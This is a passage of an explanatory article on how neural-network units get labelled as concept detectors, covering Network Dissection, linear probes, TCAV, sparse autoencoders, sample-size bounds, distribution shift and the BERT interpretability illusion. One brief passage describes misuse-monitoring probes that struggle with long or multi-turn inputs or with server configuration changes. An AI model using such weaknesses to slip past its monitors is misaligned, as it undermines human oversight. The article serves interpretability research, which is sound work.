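# How Far Concept-Detecting Units in Neural Networks Generalise, and Whether They Reveal Unanticipated Concepts

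## How a unit comes to be called a concept detector

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the list before it. Engineers choose the number of layers and the length of each list, but training determines how the numbers are computed, so nobody knows beforehand what any one number represents. Interpretability research tries to find out, and many of its results are claims such as "this part of the network detects lamps" or "this part detects lies".

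A unit is anything inside the network that yields one number per input. It may be a neuron, which is a single entry in one of the network's lists of activations, or a weighted sum of entries, which is a direction in activation space, the space with one axis per entry. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) write a unit as a function f(x) from inputs to numbers, and a concept as a function c(x) from inputs to the probability that the input has some property people can name. If a human annotator marks which inputs contain a lamp, c(x) is 1 or 0. A unit detects a concept when f and c agree, and in practice researchers check the agreement on a finite collection of inputs called the probing dataset.

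An example from the same paper shows the problem with a finite collection. A model predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays, and one of its neurons responds to markings particular to a hospital. The model's users believe that this neuron represents lung opacity. Their label will look correct as long as the marked X-rays come mostly from patients with opacities.

### Naming neurons that already exist

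In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) looked for the named visual concept that best matched each neuron in image classifiers. A neuron in these networks produces an activation for each location in the picture, so its activations have to match the concept location by location.

They first needed pictures in which somebody had marked where everything was. They merged several existing collections into one, called Broden, with labels for 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, and smaller numbers of materials, textures and colours. Most labels cover exact pixels; those for scenes and textures cover the whole image. They ran every picture through the network and recorded each neuron's map. For each neuron they set a threshold so high that the neuron exceeded it at only 0.5 per cent of all locations in the dataset. Then they enlarged the map to the size of the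 picture and treated everything above the threshold as "on". That leaves two shapes on each picture: the region M(x) where the neuron is on, and the region L(x) that carries the label for some concept. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area the shapes share divided by the area that either covers, with both areas summed over the dataset before the division:

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

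The sums include only pictures with at least one label in the concept's category, so a picture with no labelled objects does not count for or against "lamp".

A made-up dataset of three pictures with labelled objects shows how a neuron gets its name. In the first picture, a lamp covers 30 pixels and the neuron is on over 20, 10 of which are lamp pixels, so the intersection is 10 and the union is 40. The second has no lamp, but the neuron is on over 10 pixels, so the intersection is 0 and the union is 10. In the third, a lamp covers 50 pixels and the neuron stays off, so the intersection is 0 and the union is 50. The intersection over union (IoU) for the whole dataset is therefore 10/100, or 0.10. Bau and colleagues count a neuron as a detector when its IoU exceeds 0.04, so this one qualifies easily, and it is named "lamp" unless another concept scores higher. Yet the neuron covers only 10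 of the 80 lamp pixels, and 20 of the 30 pixels where it is on show something else. The name means only that lamp was the best match among the concepts tested.

The threshold also prevents neurons from scoring well against common concepts, because each neuron counts as on over only 0.5 per cent of the dataset. If a fifth of all pixels were grey, even the best possible grey neuron would score about 0.005/0.2 = 0.025 and would not get the label.

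Bau and colleagues tested the automatic labels by showing raters the image patches that most strongly activated each neuron. They used only neurons for which raters had already agreed with a description written by a person. In the last convolutional layer of one network, raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of the human ones. In the first layer, they accepted 37 and 82 per cent respectively. The method named one neuron "crosswalk", while a human observer called it "horizontal lines". Both names fit the patches shown, but only "horizontal lines" would also fit a Venetian blind.

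Bau and colleagues also tested whether individual neurons are better candidates for concept detectors than random mixtures of neurons. They applied a random rotation to a layer's 256 activations, which made each new unit a mixture of the old ones but preserved the layer's information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 per cent, so individual neurons were the better candidates, at least in that network.

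Many later methods share this skeleton, which Yan and colleagues put in one line:

chosen label = the concept c in the set C with the highest sim(f, c; D)

Here sim is a measure of agreement such as IoU, D is the probing dataset, and C is the concept set, the list of candidate names. The function f comes from the network, and the experimenter chooses the rest. A unit cannot be given a name outside C, and Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a neuron matching a sensible concept missing from Broden gets a poor score. Later researchers have mostly worked on enlarging C. Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), in *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, describe one method that allows logical combinations, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", and another, MILAN, that writes a free description with the help of an image-captioning model. A third, CLIP-Dissect, needs no annotators. It takes the images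 that activate a neuron most and uses CLIP, a model that places pictures and text in a common space, to find the closest of 20,000 common English words.

### Fitting a direction to a chosen concept

One can also begin with the concept and search for a direction that follows it. The standard tool is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, likened to a thermometer that an experimenter inserts at some layer of the network. Write h for the list of activations at that layer. For a concept that is either present or absent, the probe computes

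p(concept) = σ(w·h + b)

where w·h is a weighted sum of the activations, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b on labelled examples to reduce the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows steeply for confident wrong answers. The network itself does not change. The vector w is then the concept direction, and w·h is the unit.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used something simpler. They ran true and false statements through language models of the LLaMA-2 family, averaged the activations of each group, and subtracted:

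θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

This difference in means needs no optimisation, but a small example shows how it can find a concept's direction more accurately than a trained probe. Suppose a layer has just two activations, that truth moves them along (1, 0), and that an unrelated property, such as topic, moves them along (1, 1). True statements then lie at (1, 0) + t(1, 1) and false ones at (−1, 0) + t(1, 1), with t spread evenly between −2 and 2 in both groups. The means differ by (2, 0), which is exactly the direction of truth. Logistic regression, the usual way of fitting a linear probe, tends towards (1, −1) instead. The topic cancels out along that direction, so every true statement scores 1 and every false one −1. The probe therefore separates the data perfectly even though its direction is 45 degrees away from truth. The difference in means misclassifies some statements despite having the right direction.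 For example, it places a true statement with t = −1.5 on the false side.

For inputs drawn from the same distribution as the fitting data, Marks and Tegmark therefore add a correction and compute σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹h), where Σ is the covariance of the activations around their group means. The correction tilts the boundary to account for the topic. They found the two kinds of probe about equally accurate, but edits along the difference in means had more effect on the model's output. So the direction that best separates the probing data can differ from the direction along which the concept varies, and a high score on that data does not show which of the two a probe has found.

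Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, opened the method to any concept that a user can illustrate. The user collects a few dozen pictures of, say, striped things, and a second set of random pictures. A linear classifier learns to tell the activations of one set from those of the other, and the vector at right angles to its boundary is the concept activation vector, v. It is a linear probe with random negatives. The addition is a test of whether the vector matters to the network's answers. If g(h) is the network's score for "zebra" as a function of the activations at that layer, then

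S(x) = ∇g(h)·v

measures how fast the zebra score rises as the activations move a little towards "striped". The share of zebra pictures with S(x) above zero is the TCAV score.

Kim and colleagues point out that even a set of random pictures yields a vector, though a meaningless one. They guard against this by refitting v against fresh random negatives, typically 500 times, and keeping only concepts whose scores differ consistently from 0.5. This filters out meaningless vectors but does not establish that the name covers everything the vector encodes. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) note more generally in *Explaining Explainability* that a vector takes its label from its probing dataset, and that one labelled "striped" may also encode red.

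To grade a unit of any of these kinds, researchers often use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that the unit gives a random input with the concept a higher value than a random input without it. Suppose three inputs with the concept score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two without it score 0.5 and 0.2. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect order gives 1. Because the AUROC depends only on order, a unit can keep an AUROC of 1 on new inputs even if all its values drift upwards so far that inputs without the concept constantly exceed an alarm threshold set on the old inputs.

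### Learning a dictionary and naming it afterwards

Both approaches so far require concepts to be specified in advance, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. Researchers build SAEs because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks encode more concepts than the activation space has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles. If so, single neurons would respond to several unrelated things, as neurons in language models often do.

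Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained a small second network to take an activation vector x apart and put it back together:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc = Σ cᵢfᵢ

The first line is the encoder. M has one row for each latent, as the SAE's own units are called, and there may be many more latents than x has entries. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds x as a sum of directions fᵢ, the rows of M, each weighted by the value cᵢ of its latent. The full set of directions is the dictionary. Training minimises

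‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The right-hand term sums the values of the latents, which pushes most of them to zero, and α sets the relative weight of the two terms. Other designs drop this penalty and keep only the K largest latents for each input, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain in a short primer in *Position*.

Training an SAE favours directions that represent recurring combinations of activations, and researchers hope that these combinations correspond to concepts. Suppose the vector (1, 1) occurs often. Two unit-length latents along the axes can reconstruct it with a sparsity penalty of 1 + 1 = 2, while a single unit-length latent along the diagonal can do so with a penalty of about 1.41. Which combinations recur depends on the text used to train the SAE.

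The latents have no names, and there can be millions of them, so another language model names them. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran 10 million tokens (words or word fragments) of web text through a model and its SAE and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they gave 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked, to Llama 3.1 70B and had it write a short description. A scoring model then used the description to pick out the excerpts on which the latent was active from a mixed set ("detection"), or to judge whether the right tokens were marked ("fuzzing"). A million descriptions cost about $200.

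A latent's description depends on which excerpts it is based on. Descriptions based only on the strongest activations were precise but did not cover the weaker ones, while those based on an even spread of strengths were sometimes too broad to be informative. Some latents are hard to describe at all. In the earlier experiment by Cunningham and colleagues, GPT-4 described latents and a language model then predicted their activations from the descriptions. For the first five latents of one dictionary, the correlation between predicted and actual activations ranged from 0.57 to −0.11, with the lowest for "actions performed by a subject or object".

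### Three bodies of data

It is common to call an input "out-of-distribution" without adding which distribution is meant, and at least three are in play.

Three sets of data are involved: the data the network learned from, the probing dataset (or, for an SAE, the activations it trained on), and the inputs the unit receives once somebody relies on it. Bau and colleagues dissected networks trained on ImageNet or the Places collection of scenes, using a different set of pictures called Broden. A neuron may have specialised in something that is common in the training pictures but missing from Broden. It will then go unnamed or get the name of the nearest thing in Broden.

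Paulo and colleagues measured the same gap in SAEs with 131,000 latents for the language model Gemma 2 9B. On their 10-million-token sample, 15 per cent of the latents in an average layer never became active. On the Pile, a collection closer to the SAEs' own training data, the figure was 1 per cent. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, cite a case where a gap in the training text affected which latents the SAEs learned, not just how they were labelled. SAEs trained on pretraining text generally had no good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had one.

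The difference between the probing dataset and the inputs a probe meets in use now matters in practice, because probes monitor commercial systems for misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with very long inputs and with conversations of many turns. Such conversations are common in a chat model's training data but new to a probe fitted on short, single messages, so evidence that the network handles an input well is not evidence that the probe will.

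The server's configuration can also affect a probe's verdict a little. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) describes a test of 768 probes under different batch sizes and numerical precisions. The probes gave stable verdicts on a fixed text, but changing the configuration could change the text that the model generated and, as a result, the verdict.

### What "detects" may mean

Someone who calls a unit a lie detector may be claiming that its values separate lies from other statements, that "lie" correctly describes what it responds to, or that the network uses the unit. Any of these claims can be false while another is true.

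Separation is the easiest criterion to check and the weakest. Alain and Bengio put probes into an image network with random weights, and the error in recognising handwritten digits still fell from 8 per cent at the input to 2 per cent, although an untrained network has no concept of a seven. A good probe score shows that a linear classifier can extract the information, which is a fact about the activations and the labels together.

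Whether a label is right depends on the alternatives it was compared with. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies a label only to a unit together with its contrast set, the examples that the concept was compared with. If all the honest answers in a dataset are polite and all the lies are rude, a unit that separates them could equally well be labelled "honesty" or "politeness".

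Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, showed that a label can be inaccurate even when its score is high. They took 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose GPT-4 descriptions had scored at least 0.8 and wrote new sentences to test them. On average, a neuron was active on 64 per cent of the test phrases that its description covered, and the description covered 50 per cent of the phrases on which the neuron was active. A "days of the week" neuron responded to Wednesday in one sentence but did not respond to Thursday in another. The original score was based on only ten excerpts, five that activated the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. If a neuron responded only to "2000" but was described as "2000 and 2001", ten such excerpts would rarely include "2001", so the mistake would usually go undetected. These are old models and old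 labels, and the scoring by Paulo and colleagues is an improvement because it uses a wider range of activations and includes excerpts where the latent is inactive, though it still samples from one corpus.

Finding out whether a network uses a unit requires intervening on it. Huang and colleagues gave the model prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced the value of a supposed year neuron with its value from another prompt, and checked whether the answer changed. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their descriptions. A unit can also have a recognisable effect on the output without being a good detector. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that, when active, makes the model produce words related to reputation, though no simple description fits the inputs that activate it. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) sets both standards for a concept direction: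 its values should predict the concept, and pushing activations along it should change the model's behaviour accordingly.

### The limits as researchers have stated them

In *Toward Transparent AI*, a survey of more than 300 works, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) write that all dataset-based methods for interpreting neurons are "limited by the diversity of examples in the dataset used" and by the quality of its labels. The agreement between f and c may therefore not hold beyond the examples that established it.

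Sharkey and colleagues raise the same worry about probes, because activations have so many dimensions that a probe can easily fit an accidental correlation. They call for testing probes on out-of-distribution data that varies in ways relevant to the task. They also object that a researcher can probe only for a concept defined well enough to collect examples of it, so probing can only confirm features that someone already suspected.

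An SAE is trained without a list of concepts, so in principle it isn't limited to concepts that researchers already suspected. It is still limited by the diversity of the data. A latent can form only around something that recurs in the SAE's training data, and a language model can name the latent only from excerpts in the corpus used for labelling.

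## What a sample can and cannot guarantee about a unit

A probing dataset is only a sample, so a label may fit it by luck. Learning theorists have long studied this problem in machine learning, where an engineer starts with a concept such as "cat" and searches for a network that matches it. Yan and colleagues observe that labelling a neuron roughly reverses this search, since the researcher starts with the neuron f and searches the concept set C for a match. The similarity score corresponds to the training loss, and the probing dataset to the training set. Theorems that limit how much worse a network does on new data than on its training data therefore carry over to labels.

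Searching for the best unit for a concept and searching for the best concept for a unit can produce different pairs. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows this for sparse autoencoders. For example, in a network without a poodle neuron, the best detector of poodles may be a neuron that responds to all dogs, even though the best label for that neuron is "dog".

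### Choosing among a thousand labels

Write sim(f, c) for the agreement between unit and concept over a whole population of inputs, and sim(f, c; D) for their agreement on n inputs drawn independently from it. The simplest measure is accuracy. A threshold turns the unit's values into "on" or "off", and accuracy is the share of inputs on which the unit is on and the concept present, or the unit off and the concept absent. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such a share can stray from its true value:

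P(|sim(f, c; D) − sim(f, c)| ≥ r) ≤ 2·exp(−2nr²)

That would be enough for a researcher with a single concept in mind. But the best of 1,000 candidates may owe its place to chance, so the limit has to hold for all of them at once. Yan and colleagues allow each candidate a failure probability of δ/|C|, where |C| is the number of candidates. The chance that at least one fails is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, which is δ. This step is called a union bound. Setting the right-hand side above to δ/|C| and solving for r gives

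r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's score on the sample is within r of its true score. Now let ĉ be the label with the highest score on the sample and c\* the one with the highest true score. The true score of ĉ is at most r below its sample score, which is at least as high as that of c\*, which in turn is at most r below the true score of c\*. Hence

sim(f, ĉ) ≥ sim(f, c\*) − 2r

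With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 inputs and 95 per cent confidence, r is about 0.023, so the chosen label's accuracy is within 0.046 of the best candidate's. Adding candidates raises r only slightly because r depends on the logarithm of their number. The 20,000 words used by CLIP-Dissect would raise r to 0.026, and allowing every ten-word description made from those words would raise it to 0.072.

Fitting a linear probe means choosing a classifier to match a concept, as in ordinary learning, but from infinitely many candidates. The theorems therefore replace ln|C| with the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that classifiers of a given type can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers, this is one more than the number of activations. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) restates a classic theorem that the number of examples needed grows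 in proportion to the VC dimension. The theorem gives no useful guarantee for a probe fitted to a few hundred examples of 4,000 activations each.

### Rare concepts

For the AUROC, the margin also depends on ρ, the share of inputs that have the concept:

r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2ρ(1 − ρ)n )

If the concept occurs once in 1,000 inputs, a sample of 10,000 has about ten positive examples, and r rises from 0.023 to about 0.73. This guarantee is useless, because guessing and perfect order are only 0.5 apart. Bringing r back to 0.023 would take about 10 million inputs. These are worst-case figures, though. When Yan and colleagues matched the final-layer neurons of an image classifier to the ImageNet classes they predict, the AUROC estimates were much better than in their synthetic test. They guess that these neurons separate their classes unusually well.

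Accuracy converged fastest in the simulations, for both common and rare concepts, but one simulated neuron shows why this is a doubtful reason to prefer it. The neuron is on for 5 per cent of inputs and has to be matched with a concept that occurs in one input in 1,000. It is on for 90 per cent of the inputs with the concept, but fewer than 2 per cent of the inputs that turn it on have the concept. Its accuracy is still 95.08 per cent. An equally rare concept unrelated to the neuron would score 94.91 per cent, because on almost every input the neuron is off and the concept is absent.

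The related and unrelated concepts differ by 0.0017, far less than the 0.046 that the guarantee allows, so the theorem does not rule out choosing an irrelevant label. Making 2r smaller than that difference would take more than 7 million inputs. With AUROC, the same two concepts score about 0.93 and 0.5, and about 120,000 inputs would be enough. AUROC is the better measure for this choice, even though its r is over 30 times as large, because the choice depends on how large r is relative to the differences between candidates.

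AUROC has a different weakness, which is that it can be high for a concept much narrower than the one a neuron detects. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pictures show dogs, ten of them poodles, and a neuron responds equally to every dog and to nothing else. Its AUROC for "poodle" is above 0.99, because the 90 other dogs are a tiny part of the negatives. Its IoU for "poodle" is only 0.1. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, turned this observation into two tests. They took the correct concept for a neuron and either deleted half its labels at random or added as many false labels as there were true ones. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. They also checked how well each measure ranked correct concepts above wrong ones for neurons whose function they knew, with 1 as a perfect result.

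| Measure | r for the rare concept, 10,000 inputs | Neurons whose score fell after deletions | Neurons whose score fell after additions | Ranking of correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.023 | 24% | 70% | 0.72 |
| AUROC | 0.73 | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
| IoU | 0.10 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |

The r for IoU assumes the neuron above, because IoU uses only the 500 or so inputs where the neuron is on or the concept is present. Correlation between activations and labels did best in the ranking test, at 0.88, and passed the other two tests.

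### What a stable label shows

Yan and colleagues also measure how much a label depends on the sample. They draw a new dataset of the same size from the probing dataset with replacement, so some inputs repeat and others are left out. They then label the neuron again, and repeat the whole process 100 times. The share of runs that produce a label is its stability score. To get a set of plausible names instead of a single one, they add labels, most frequent first, until the set accounts for 95 of the runs.

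For the image classifier ResNet-50, the most frequent label appeared in 79 per cent of runs with Network Dissection and 67 per cent with CLIP-Dissect. For ConvNeXt-Base the order was reversed, with 28 per cent for Network Dissection and 54 per cent for CLIP-Dissect. For an average ConvNeXt neuron, it took seven Network Dissection labels to cover 90 per cent of the runs.

A low score is a clear warning, but a high score is weaker evidence because every resample is drawn from the same inputs. For the X-ray neuron that responds to a hospital's markings, "lung opacity" can be selected in all 100 runs if every marked X-ray in the dataset shows lung opacity and "hospital marking" is not among the candidates.

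Yan and colleagues prove a lower limit on the chance that their set contains the right concept, provided that concept is in C and scores higher than every other candidate by some margin in the population. In the example with 1,000 candidates, an accuracy margin of 0.046 keeps the chance of a wrong label from one fresh sample below 5 per cent. The proof then treats the 100 runs as independent trials, but they are not independent because they all reuse one dataset and share whatever is unusual about it, so the stated coverage is best read as a rough guide.

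### When the population changes

The theorem on the choice of label applies only to the population from which the inputs were drawn. That population is hard to define for a merged collection such as Broden, because no camera or website produces pictures in those proportions. Anyone who uses the unit on inputs from another population needs a bound on how much its accuracy can change.

Call the old distribution of inputs P and the new one Q. Their total variation distance, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to the same set of inputs. The inputs on which a unit and a concept agree form one such set, so

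|accuracy on Q − accuracy on P| ≤ TV(P, Q)

Suppose P is nine-tenths photographs and one-tenth drawings, and Q is half and half, with the same kinds of photographs and drawings. The total variation distance between them is 0.4, so a unit with an accuracy of 0.97 on P must have an accuracy of at least 0.57 on Q. Comparing how often each kind of input occurs gives a better bound. Drawings are five times as common in Q as in P, and photographs are rarer, so the error rate rises from 3 to at most 15 per cent, even if all the errors are on drawings. Aaronson and colleagues prove a learning theorem using this kind of ratio. But if P contains no drawings and Q contains only drawings, the ratio has no upper limit and the distance is 1. The accuracy on Q can then be anything from 0 to 1, however large the sample from P was.

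Total variation counts every difference between P and Q, including differences that could not affect the detector's errors. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, replaced it with a distance that depends on the type of detector. For a detector f of that type, such as a linear probe with a threshold, they prove

error on Q ≤ error on P + ½·d(P, Q) + λ

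The error on P is the share of old inputs that the detector f gets wrong. The term d is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of detectors of the same type, between how often the pair disagrees on P and how often it disagrees on Q. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of errors on P and Q that any single detector of the type achieves, and g is the detector that achieves it. On Q, the error of f is at most the error of g plus the rate at which f and g disagree. That rate is at most ½·d higher on Q than on P. On P, f and g disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their errors there. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

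A large λ means that no single direction works on both kinds of input. It can also mean that the labels have changed meaning, for instance because a second team of annotators uses "toxic" more broadly. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) calls a change in labelling "posterior drift" and a change in the inputs themselves "covariate shift". Measuring λ requires labelled examples from Q, and anyone who has those can test the unit on them directly.

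The distance d can be estimated without labels, but this adds a further term to the bound for sampling error. For probes on just 100 activations, with 10,000 inputs from each distribution, that term is about 1.8, which is already above the maximum possible error rate of 1. Even with unlimited data, ½·d equals 1 whenever a linear classifier can perfectly separate old activations from new ones. Aaronson and colleagues write that the condition for a useful bound is virtually never met in the cases people care about. When the bound is vacuous, this kind of reasoning can't rule out that the detector will fail, though it may still work.

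### Dogs, cats and grue

More data of the old kind would not help. The philosopher Nelson Goodman explained why in 1946 with an invented colour word. In Aaronson and colleagues' version, a thing is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue after that. Every green emerald found so far equally supports the claims that emeralds are green and that they are grue, but the first claim implies that emeralds will be green in 2031 and the second that they will be blue.

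The same construction works for labels. Let a picture show a "dat" if it is a photograph of a dog or a drawing of a cat. In a probing dataset of photographs, "dog" and "dat" apply to exactly the same pictures, so any measure of similarity between a neuron and a label gives both labels the same score, whatever the neuron and however many photographs there are. Researchers label a neuron "dog" rather than "dat" because "dat" is not in their concept set.

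By Goodman's argument about colours, whether "dat" seems contrived depends on the words a speaker grew up with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" would find "green" contrived, since it would mean "grue until 2030 and bleen thereafter". *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) recounts that Goodman concluded that only long use favours "green", and that W. V. Quine added that evolution had fitted human perception to properties that were useful to track. That may justify trust in human categories when humans make the predictions, but it is weaker support for a neuron's label, because a network has a different history. Buckner describes experiments by Ilyas and colleagues in which networks trained only on adversarial images, which carry changes designed to fool a classifier, went on to classify ordinary pictures well. The networks had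 learned patterns that people can't see but that predict the right label.

The problem also arises with ordinary concepts such as "lung opacity" and "hospital marking", which can coincide on every X-ray in a dataset. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) treats grue as the simplest illustration of the problem and argues that a solution has to cover more than that one case.

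Researchers with access to a network have one advantage over Goodman, because they can show it a drawing today, while nobody can yet inspect an emerald from 2031. The difficulty remains for the kinds of input that nobody thought to try.

### An assumption that would license extrapolation

Observed agreement alone doesn't determine how often two rules agree on new inputs, so any guarantee requires an assumption about how the old and new inputs are related. For inputs described by a list of features, Aaronson and colleagues propose assuming that the features on which either the learned rule or the true rule depends have the same joint distribution in P and Q. The two rules then agree equally often on both distributions, because no other feature affects either rule. P and Q may differ completely in every other feature, so the result can hold even when their total variation distance is 1.

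They combine this with a preference for sparse rules, which use few features. "Green" depends only on whether the stone is an emerald, "grue" also on the date. If the true rule uses at most k of n features, then with high probability every rule of that size that fits the training data has an error of at most ε on all such Q, given enough examples. The number required grows roughly as

(d + k·log n) / ε

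where d here stands for the VC dimension of rules on k features.

A rule that fits the training sample can fail on new data even when the features the true rule uses stay the same. For example, if the top-left pixel is red in every training picture of cats and dogs, a rule that swaps "cat" and "dog" whenever that pixel is yellow fits the training pictures perfectly. It gets every new picture with a yellow top-left pixel wrong, although the animals are the same as before.

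Their experiment with census data is consistent with the theory. They fitted models to data on Californians and used them to predict whether people in Texas earned more than $50,000. Balanced accuracy in Texas (the average of the accuracies on high and low earners) was 86.8 per cent when the models used about 100 of the 711 columns and 77.3 per cent when they used about 700, while accuracy on held-out Californians hardly changed. The larger models used columns whose distributions differed more between the states. The experiment did not check the theorem's condition, which concerns the joint distribution of features, because checking it requires knowing which features the true rule uses.

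For a fitted direction, the natural version of the assumption is about activations, and Aaronson and colleagues prove it for rules that depend on only a few directions in a space. A linear probe depends on one direction. If the concept does too, activations on new inputs need to look the same only in the plane that contains both directions, and they can change along the other few thousand.

A preference for simple labels is a reason to label a trained neuron "dog" instead of "dat", but it doesn't affect which features the neuron uses. A neuron with a simple label may still depend on the background or on one red pixel. Predicting its behaviour beyond the sample therefore requires an assumption about the neuron itself. Researchers can test parts of that assumption by changing one feature of an input at a time and checking whether the neuron's value changes.

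## How a neuron's label changes with the dataset

Researchers can check a unit's label by labelling the same unit again with different data. When they have done this, many of the labels have changed.

### One neuron, three descriptions

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied what single neurons represent in BERT, a 2018 language model whose final layer turns a sentence into 768 numbers. For each neuron, they read the sentences that activated it most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences in a collection of questions from the website Quora were questions about what a song meant. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. In online novels, they described characters handling an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher who had only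 one of these collections would have confidently described the neuron in a way that failed on the other two, even though the network was the same.

To see how common this was, they ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT: 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 sentences from a Wikipedia question-answering dataset, 203,736 from Wikipedia at large and 198,085 from novels. Two annotators then judged each set of ten sentences from one corpus, deciding whether at least three shared a topic, a phrase or some other property. Some sets contained the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, some contained those that scored highest along a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, and some contained sentences drawn at random from the corpus. The annotators knew which corpus they were reading but not whether the set was a random draw.

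| Source of the ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 neurons | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| 33 random directions | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| 29 random draws | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. The more troubling result is that random directions looked as meaningful as the neurons. The samples are small, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the BERT study gives no confidence intervals, so neurons might still be somewhat better than random directions. But the gap between either group and the random draws is too large to be due to chance.

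In the image network that Bau and colleagues dissected, by contrast, random mixtures of neurons detected far fewer concepts than individual neurons did. The two results are compatible because the BERT test was much easier to pass. Its annotators could name anything a few sentences had in common, while Bau and colleagues scored each unit against fixed labels over a whole dataset.

### Why ten sentences have something in common

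Part of the explanation is that the corpora lie in separate regions of BERT's activation space. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its activations with high accuracy. Each corpus can be thought of as a cloud of points on a map, with a neuron's activation as the distance north. The most northerly points in the Quora cloud may be questions about songs, while those in the Wikipedia cloud, far to the east, may be dated events. The songs and dates need not have anything in common except a similar activation on that neuron.

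A neuron's top sentences in different corpora often activate it to different degrees. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the ranges of a neuron's ten strongest activations in pairs of corpora and found that they overlapped in only 38 per cent of cases. In the rest, every top sentence from one corpus activated the neuron more than any sentence from the other.

This explains why the patterns differ between corpora, but not why there are patterns at all. They suggest that patterns arise because similar sentences lie close together in the space. If a question about a song lies far along a direction, other questions about songs probably lie near it, so the top ten sentences will share a subject even if the direction itself means nothing. They tested this by comparing the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. The overlap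 averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for directions without one. The difference is statistically clear, but both figures are low on a scale that runs to 1, so it is hard to say how much of the effect this clustering explains.

A few odd sentences also appeared in the top ten for many neurons. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most outlying 1 per cent of Quora questions filled 48 per cent of all top-ten places. Excluding these questions, or even the most outlying 10 per cent, did not remove the illusion. Differences between annotators also contributed, as one of the six found 1.6 patterns per direction and another only 0.56.

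Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a network might represent a concept such as mathematics:

- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving along it leads to more sentences about mathematics.
- A dataset-level concept has a direction that works only in the region where one dataset's sentences lie.
- A local concept is a cluster of sentences about mathematics, with no direction along which they become more common.

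To look for directions, they sorted each corpus by a neuron's activation, split it into five equal groups, and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. By chance, this would happen one time in 60, or 1.7 per cent. Within a single corpus, it happened for between 23 and 30 per cent of the pairs of neuron and word. Only about 1.6 per cent of pairs rose in all four corpora or fell in all four. That is still about 25 times the rate expected if the corpora were unrelated, so BERT does seem to have global directions, though the words with the most of them were common ones such as "can", "is" and "are". Most of the patterns found in one corpus did not hold in all four, and there was no way to tell from that corpus alone which ones would.

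### The same image model, labelled with two sets of pictures

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues reported a similar result for image models in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023). They applied Network Dissection twice to a classifier that sorts pictures into 365 kinds of scene, once with 19,733 pictures from the ADE20k dataset and once with 10,103 from Pascal. Both datasets are parts of Broden, the merged dataset that Bau and colleagues used. In the layer before the output, 123 neurons passed the usual threshold with both datasets, an IoU above 0.04.

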